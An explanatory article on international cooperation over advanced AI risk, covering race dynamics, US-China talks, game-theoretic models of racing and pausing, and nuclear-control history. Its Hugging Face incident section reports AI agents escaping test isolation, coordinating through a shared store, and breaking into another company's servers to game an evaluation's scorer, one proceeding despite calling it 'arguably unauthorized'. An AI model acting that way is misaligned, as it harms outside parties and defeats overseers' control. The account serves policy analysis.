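# International cooperation on advanced AI risk, and how researchers and laboratories press for it

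## Why no laboratory or country slows down alone

International cooperation on advanced AI risk means attempts to agree across borders on limiting, monitoring or slowing the development of the most capable AI systems. Governments would have to make these agreements, but the companies and researchers who build the systems also press for agreements. The idea draws heavily on arms control, except that private companies build AI systems and sell them to the public.

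Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and loosely the companies that build them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) mostly means AI that matches skilled people at most mental work, but definitions vary so much that a claim about AGI is hard to interpret without knowing whose definition the speaker is using. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in most fields. Since September 2026, however, the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, because President Donald Trump dislikes the older term. In ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House's text on an agreement uses "SI incidents" where the Chinese State Council's text on the same agreement uses "AI incidents". An American official who speaks of superintelligence may therefore mean any AI, including an ordinary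 chatbot.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. People count it in chips or in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. Proposals for agreements often mention compute because chips are expensive physical objects made in a few factories, whereas anyone can copy code.

Pacing is the newest of these terms and the least settled. It means deliberately setting the speed at which frontier capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter and found "pacing" too vague to act on. IFP proposes identifying the research activities likely to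 pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and giving any company that crosses a threshold incentives to move chips and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI. Under that definition, a "paced" frontier could still advance much faster than today's.

### The coordination problem

Two companies may both prefer that everyone slow down. But if only one does, it loses customers, investors and staff, and its competitor builds the dangerous system anyway. So a company that expects its rival to carry on will carry on too. The rival reasons the same way, and both race although neither wants to. This can happen even if neither is reckless, because each lacks a reason to believe that the other will stop. Much of the work on AI agreements therefore concerns verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping its side.

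Some actors would keep racing even if the rival stopped, because they value a lead more than the added safety. Verifying that the rival had stopped would not persuade them to stop too, unless they also stood to lose something by racing or gain something by stopping. Game theorists have modelled both this situation and the one in which each side would stop if the other did. Which of the two describes the United States and China is disputed, and public statements support both views. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urges the two countries to work together against shared risks. Ten days later, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

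On the surface, the companies are reluctant racers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. The Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) pointed out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that they were under pressure from competition at home and abroad, a White House anxious to keep its edge over China, and the stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing. OpenAI said, however, that it would not go public that year while its safety work continued.

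Outsiders have some reason to doubt chief executives who say rivals keep them from slowing down, because one who wants to win the race can say the same thing as one who hates it. Altman himself said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Companies also sometimes pause on their own. OpenAI delayed frontier training runs in the summer of 2026 after its own agents had broken into another company. But it paused to make repairs, which sets a company back much less than a standing decision to move more slowly than its competitors.

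A government can solve the problem among its own companies by binding all of them at once. The same problem then arises between countries, since American law does not bind laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou. Amodei proposes a mutual speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent, and he argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going somewhat fast instead of extremely fast. That seems plausible if both sides slow down, but a country that did so alone could lose a good deal more.

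### Which dangers cross borders

People who call for cooperation often fail to distinguish three dangers that need different amounts of it. One is loss of control, where an AI system takes harmful actions that nobody directed. Another is misuse, where criminals or terrorists use AI to hack or to build a biological weapon. The third is conflict between states, either over military uses of AI or because one government mistakes an accident for an attack.

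Much of the work to prevent loss of control is domestic. A government can require its own companies to contain and monitor the models they test and to report what goes wrong. It can't require this of a laboratory abroad, yet an AI system may cause damage outside the country where it was developed. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reported. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to warn each other.

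A country can make its companies refuse dangerous requests and can harden its hospitals and power grids, but these measures only partly protect it from AI misuse. IFP worries most about "offense-dominant" fields, in which defenders can't build protection in time. It points to research in which current models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. An engineered virus would spread across borders. Open-weight models cross borders too, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's supervision, so a release that one country permits affects the others.

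Conflict between states is the danger that no country can handle through domestic policy alone, although a government can reduce it somewhat through rules for its own armed forces. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom Agence France-Presse quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

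IFP adds the risk that power concentrates in a company that pulls far ahead of everyone else, which is mainly a problem for that company's home country. It concedes that all of these risks are hard to evaluate with the existing evidence.

### Who would have to agree, and how far apart they are

Only a few parties would have to agree to a slowdown. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the strongest Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. The two governments would also have to agree. In practice, so would the places that supply advanced chips and the equipment to make them: Taiwan, which makes most of the leading chips; the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make essential chipmaking machines; and South Korea, which makes much of the memory. Countries that host large data centres matter too, because a company can rent computing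 power that it is not allowed to buy.

Companies on both sides face commercial pressure. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and its market value had reached about $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single capabilities index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also estimated that open-weight models, the strongest of which now come mostly from China, have trailed closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, by an average of four months since January 2026. CAISI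 tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the leading American models.

Much of the spread probably comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose data developers can't access. The private figures deserve more trust because a developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The results for Kimi K3, the very large open-weight model that Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, call for similar caution because Moonshot chose which tests to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) recounts that those results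 put Kimi K3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, and that the argument over whether the gap had closed started again.

The American lead is somewhere between four and ten months, with the higher half of that range more believable for general ability. If American companies stopped for half a year while Chinese ones kept their pace, they would lose most of that lead. But some of the Chinese progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP wants several US agencies to work against the practice. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on it, an American pause would slow them too, and American companies would lose less of their lead than if Chinese progress were independent.

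Analysts disagree on whether a small American lead over China helps or hurts the chances of a deal. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Agence France-Presse that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve discussions. Both can be right, since McGuire is describing Beijing's incentives and Chan is describing Washington's.

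### The Hugging Face incident

Most demands for international action since the summer of 2026 cite the same July incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a longer technical report, and an outside inquiry by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk.

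OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in sealed virtual computers. To measure their full ability, it left out some of the safeguards in its public products. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a snippet of data, the "flag", as proof. Some of the tasks turned out to have no solution. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

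OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and on July 8 some of them found a way to leave messages there. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these credentials and previously unknown flaws in the company's software to run code on dozens of its servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

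The agents did all this to pass a test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI put more weight on agents looking for solutions online. OpenAI's scorer never checked how the flags were obtained, so the break-in gained the agents nothing. At least one agent wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead.

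OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, agents in training runs used the software store to leave notes and reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of it. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, as OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report. The store broke down on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on July 7, a day before the messages started again. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems.

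How much the episode proves is debatable. The models were running a hacking test with safeguards off, OpenAI never intended to release the main one, and the company says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour. The outside investigators spent six days on site over three visits and looked almost only at July 7 to 13. They relied on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Still, containment failed at one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, and hundreds of agents together did things that no single agent could have done. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of pacing capabilities when safety requires it. One of the investigators, writing in a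 personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thought it might be the last such warning.

For relations between states, the delay in identifying the source may matter more than the hacking. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents on July 20, nine days after the main intrusion began. If the target had been a Chinese government network, American officials could not have given Beijing a true explanation during those nine days, because nobody in the United States had one.

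### The position in early December 2026

No state has agreed to limit the development of AI. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September and plan an incident channel to warn each other of dangerous events involving AI. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That same week the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on advanced chips, and Trump spoke out against global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On December 1 several European Union ministers called for a global safety agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, while Germany's digital minister said Europe still had to catch up with the leading developers.

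Different kinds of evidence each partly answer whether rivals could agree to slow down together. Formal models can show which assumptions lead rivals to race and which let an agreement hold, but not whether the United States and China fit those assumptions. History is a better guide to that, because scientists have pressed for controls on nuclear and biological research before, and some treaties have depended on the consent of industry. Those cases can show what moved governments then, allowing for the differences in technology. Draft agreements test whether anyone can write terms precise enough to sign, and engineering work on verification helps show whether a signatory could detect cheating. The record of what researchers, laboratories and governments have said and done is the best check on their sincerity. Opinion surveys can measure how much support people say they would give a limit,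 and simulation games give some idea of how people behave when they play a leader in a crisis, though with nothing real at stake.

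## Models of races and of agreements between rivals

Game theorists study races with small mathematical models. Each player chooses an action, and the choices together decide what everyone gets. The modeller has to specify what the players want, what they know and when they can respond, and then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would want to change only their own.

### Cutting corners to finish first

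Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 therefore has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

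A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins, and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams can see each other's capability, the leader chooses the highest level of safety that gives its rival no reason to overtake. Suppose the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the rival lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s, where e is the rival's enmity. The rival gains nothing by overtaking when s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if that ratio is above 1.

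With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk drops to 40 percent. Doubling the lead while enmity stays at 1 would have the same effect. The model therefore gives some support both to protecting a national lead and to improving relations between the racers.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, between zero and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With enmity at 1 and the maximum at 2, their formulas give two teams no risk if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. For five teams, the figures are 60, 67 and 67 percent. Knowledge raises the risk because a team that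 knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

Both results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats many others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. The result on information is a weaker argument against openness between rivals than it seems, because in the model each team chooses its level of safety only once and there is no agreement that openness could help to enforce.

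Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors increase the risk. They model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it toward speed and makes AGI, once built, more likely to prove disastrous. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, though they would also concentrate power in fewer companies.

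### When restraint can hold

Real rivals can watch each other and respond, which game theorists model by repeating the game. Suppose that each month a country gets 3 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, and 5 if it races in secret while the other holds back. Cheating gets the country more in any single month but may leave it with less over many months, because the other side will start racing too once it finds out.

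The discount factor, δ, determines how much later months count. If δ is 0.9 a month, a payoff next month is worth nine tenths of the same payoff today. Suppose that cheating goes unnoticed for L months. A country that keeps the agreement gets 3 every month. One that cheats gets 5 for L months and 1 from then on, which is worth the same as getting 5 − 4δ^L every month. Restraint holds if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, which means that δ^L must be at least 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the other side must catch the cheating within six months.

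The six-month limit depends heavily on the payoffs. If the payoff from successful cheating were 10 instead of 5, the limit would drop to two months. If mutual racing were bad enough to have a payoff of −5, the limit would rise to 15 months. Patience matters even more. With the original payoffs and a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the limit would be 68 months. But the discount factor also has to include the chance that the game ends, so a government that expects somebody to win the race within two years will act impatiently, however far ahead it normally plans.

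*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, presents a richer model with two profit-seeking companies. Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is slower than the companies' top speed. When the more advanced company's capability exceeds what safety knowledge covers, the companies risk a disaster that would end both their profits; otherwise there is no risk. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

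The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two thresholds. Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does. Between the thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, which leaves a fairly wide range between them. In that range both companies would do better by pacing, so an agreement would only have to change what each expects the other to do.

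In this model, pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater, or the companies are more patient. Fudenberg and Koh also examined the case where companies can hide their models until release, which delays a rival's reaction and makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that speeds up in secret builds a lead of (1 − g) times the delay, and it keeps that lead while both race. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, and when it is low, pacing fails even with full openness. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay with embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's.

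Better monitoring can also backfire until detection is fast enough. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study companies that can stop only once, and permanently. If news of a stop travels very slowly, racing forever becomes self-enforcing, because a company that stops can't count on its rival following in time. With faster news, each company is tempted to wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. At moderate levels of trust, this temptation can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only still faster detection restores it.

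### If a lead ends the game

In the repeated game, punishment deters only if there is a later round in which to punish. If a few months of secret work gave a country an AI system that could disarm its rivals, their return to racing would hardly matter to it. Its payoff would stay at 5 in each round instead of falling to 1. Because cooperating would have earned it only 3 per round, it would do better by defecting at any discount factor.

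*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this objection into a model of two countries that agree to pause. In the model, a country that secretly reaches its rival's frozen level before anyone reacts wins permanently, so detection helps only if it comes in time for the rival to restart. In Gan's example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. A country that cheats therefore gets 1 if caught in time and 3.2 if not. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent.

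The low figure of 32 percent depends on a breakout being worth only a little more than a pause, so it may not answer the objection. With the other numbers unchanged, a breakout worth 10 would require an 83 percent chance of detection, and monitoring that good would cost each country more than it gained from the agreement. Even at 32 percent, a country that cheated would escape detection about two times in three.

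The pause also becomes harder to enforce as it goes on. Both sides keep adding chips, so a secret project would move faster in the second year than in the first. In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. As the time to react shrinks, the two sides need more monitoring, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan concedes that there is no evidence on how much countries value survival and control, so these dates are illustrations, but the finding that the time to react shrinks looks more dependable.

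The same model can be used to estimate what a leader would lose by pausing alone. A follower that learns by copying slows down as it approaches the leader, because there is less left to copy, so a six-month lead could last 12 months. But Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards from it. For the lead to last that long, copying would have to account for about four fifths of the follower's initial progress, and nobody has measured whether it does.

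### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, answer the decisive-lead objection differently. If inspectors could spot any cheating immediately, a country that broke the agreement would get no head start, because its rival would respond just as it would have without an agreement. The rival would lose nothing by having signed, and both would save the cost of an arms race until one of them cheated. So an agreement can hold however great the temptation to cheat. This assumes that the rival can still respond as fast as before. A country that had moved its researchers and chips to other work might need months to bring them back.

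Draft agreements can be compared by how much each would improve a country's chance of winning the AI race if that country broke the agreement first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the question of which kind of agreement would keep that gain smallest. Terms that look strict could do badly on this test if they left the countries that complied unable to restart AI development quickly.

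Coe and Vaynman argue that states sign few arms control agreements because inspectors who check whether a country is cheating may also learn where its weapons are, how good they are and how to attack them. Inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s because it feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. As a result, the inspections never reassured the world that his weapons programmes had ended, although Iraq had suspended them by 1996.

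The conflict is worst when the banned activity is small, quick or hard to tell from civilian work, and when other secrets sit in the same place. AI has some of these features. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a forbidden training run may use the same chips in the same building as ordinary commercial computing, next to trained models worth billions of dollars and perhaps military work. An inspector with enough access to rule out the forbidden run might also be able to steal a model. Much of the engineering work on verification is meant to avoid this. Gan's model leaves the problem out, because in it monitoring costs money but reveals no secrets.

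Two countries can face this conflict to different degrees. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less threatening where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them than where the state controls both the sites and the press. Equal inspection rights could therefore be a larger concession for China than for the United States. Uncertainty from a change of leader or from social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

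### Sabotage, or a race not worth winning

Rivals might hold each other back without signing anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers are heading for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that a rival's vastly more powerful AI would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so the state will disable the project before it succeeds. Because every state knows this, a bid for dominance looks pointless. A state could start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and leave physical attacks on data centres as a last resort.

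This argument is attractive because it requires no trust. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a standoff as a possible default and cites the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. But it holds that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the ability to sabotage will last, because AI may improve surveillance and cyber defence so much that covert sabotage stops working. The threat would then depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

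Observing the other side's projects may be just as hard. A government would have to judge from outside whether a rival's training run was about to produce something decisive, and a mistake could start a war over an ordinary product. It would also have to tell sabotage from accident, and even OpenAI needed nine days in July 2026 to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from similar premises and conclude that racing is self-defeating. People who want the United States to race tend to assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But the more decisive the advantage, the more reason a rival has to go to war before it loses the race. They also argue that a race would make loss of control more likely and undermine liberal democracy. *Superintelligence and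 the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would stop if the other did, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would race regardless. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma because it treats defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a prospective one. In its formula, a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for a disaster that hits both, so racing is almost certain to come out as the better choice. Still, some governments may think this way, and warnings about shared survival would not move them much. A supporter of racing could also accept that advanced AI would give the winner a decisive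 advantage but deny that a careful front-runner would lose control of it.

The two sides may disagree mainly about how bad losing control would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats that harm as a variable. In its model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and a full pause carries none. If governments think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with the benefit of winning, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they think the harm would be enormous, both pause without needing an agreement. At some levels of harm in between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. At others, the leader pauses while the government behind races, hoping to overtake.

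Roussel and colleagues believe that leaders increasingly fear losing control, which would make a moratorium more likely to hold. They rely on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what the American or Chinese government would accept. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. None of this makes the mathematics wrong, but the assumption that a pause removes all risk favours a moratorium.

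### What the modellers have to assume

Nearly all of these models have two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. In reality, several companies in each country compete with one another while their governments bargain, and a government may not know what its own companies are doing. In some of Gan's simulations, domestic limits make the leading country's own development safer but raise the risk for the world, because they give an unrestrained follower time to catch up while AI is at its most dangerous.

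Small differences in definition can reverse a result. Gan counts a breakout as decisive when the follower overtakes the leader's frozen level. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes that level, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If only finishing first counted, cheating would have gained the follower nothing. Results also depend on the assumed source of danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, developing new technology creates the risk, so stopping ends it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, AI models that have advanced beyond safety knowledge stay dangerous during a pause until that knowledge catches up. Game theory can't determine which assumption is closer to the truth about AI.

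Modellers also disagree about the effect of information. Openness usually raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose once, but mostly helps in Fudenberg and Koh's, where companies can respond to what they see. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied a race in which waiting gives the racers time to learn, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how uncertainty about capabilities and the decisiveness of the race affect the risk. For AI, the effect of openness probably depends on whether a rival that learns something alarming can do anything other than speed up.

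When a model has more than one equilibrium, it doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Even in Gan's model, two governments could sign an agreement, pay for the inspections and then both race anyway, because each expected the other to.

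## Scientists who pressed for nuclear and biological controls

In some of the models, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each government believes about the danger and its rival. Scientists have tried to change such beliefs before, usually about technology that they or their colleagues had built. It is hard to tell how often they succeeded, because a government that followed their advice may have wanted to do the same thing anyway.

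### The warnings of 1945

Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, sent the government a secret report in June 1945, two months before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons could last only a few years, because foreign physicists knew the basic science and a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium. It said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

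Franck and colleagues opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning, because other countries would then distrust an American offer to ban it. They suggested demonstrating it to foreign representatives in a desert or on a barren island instead. Even if an agreement was hopeless and an arms race was coming, they argued, the United States should not use the bomb at once, because keeping it hidden until the country could make bombs in quantity would delay the race.

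They also sketched two systems of control. An international board could ration uranium ore so tightly that no country could make explosives from it, which would rule out nuclear power too. Or countries could produce as much uranium as they liked while the board accounted for every pound. Under either system they wanted real checks, because "No paper agreement can be sufficient".

On June 21 the committee advising President Harry Truman on the bomb repeated its earlier view that there was no alternative to using it. Its scientific panel, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, had said it could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Physicists disagreed about using the bomb, so the government could follow the ones it preferred.

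Leo Szilard, a physicist on the Chicago committee, then tried to reach the president directly. In July, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Truman in *A Petition to the President of the United States* not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who held the petition until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman ever saw it.

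Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the Chicago laboratory had already finished its main work on the project, which gave its scientists time for second thoughts. Having finished probably also weakened their position, because the project no longer depended on them.

### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, physicists became famous and politicians listened to them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the physicists formed campaign groups, spoke on the radio and lobbied in Washington for international control of atomic energy. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which asked a board of consultants for a plan. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked and drafted most of their report.

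Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, argued that inspection alone would not be enough. They proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations and do peaceful research under licence. Cheating would be much easier to recognise, because any government found running a dangerous plant would be in violation, whatever it said the plant was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would end up far ahead if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil.

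The plan needed a clear way to separate dangerous activities from harmless ones. Oppenheimer hoped to do this by "denaturing" reactor fuel, adding an isotope that would make it unsuitable for bombs but still usable for power. Barnard and colleagues admitted that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Groves and several scientists attacked the idea soon after the report came out, and it never became a reliable safeguard.

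Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the scientists' plan but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. In his June 14, 1946 speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the Authority should manage all large-scale production of fissionable material, own the product and hold the sole right to research atomic explosives.

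Baruch's biggest change was to propose fixed penalties that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto. Oppenheimer's group had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history. Baruch reasoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debate.

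Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson thought the clause hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could respond however they liked, including by war, whether or not that power vetoed a resolution. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch had emphasized the veto so much in public that he could no longer compromise on it.

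The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. The Authority would first survey every country's uranium and thorium, then take over mines and plants in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have revealed its resources at the start, while the Americans could still have withdrawn and kept their bombs and the new information. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to asking an opponent to show his only two cards and then deciding whether to continue the game.

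Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet counterproposal five days after Baruch's speech. It put disarmament before inspection, reversing the order in Baruch's plan. Countries would ban atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and punish violators under their own laws. The Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them.

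Stalin would probably have refused in any case. In August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Inspections might have revealed targets for American bombers, and the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations.

The Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn may have had a small effect on his government's position. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, he wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in October 1946 to warn that the Soviet case looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within a month Molotov proposed adding permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin approved. The change made the Soviet position easier to defend in public but did not slow the bomb programme. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted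 for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going any further.

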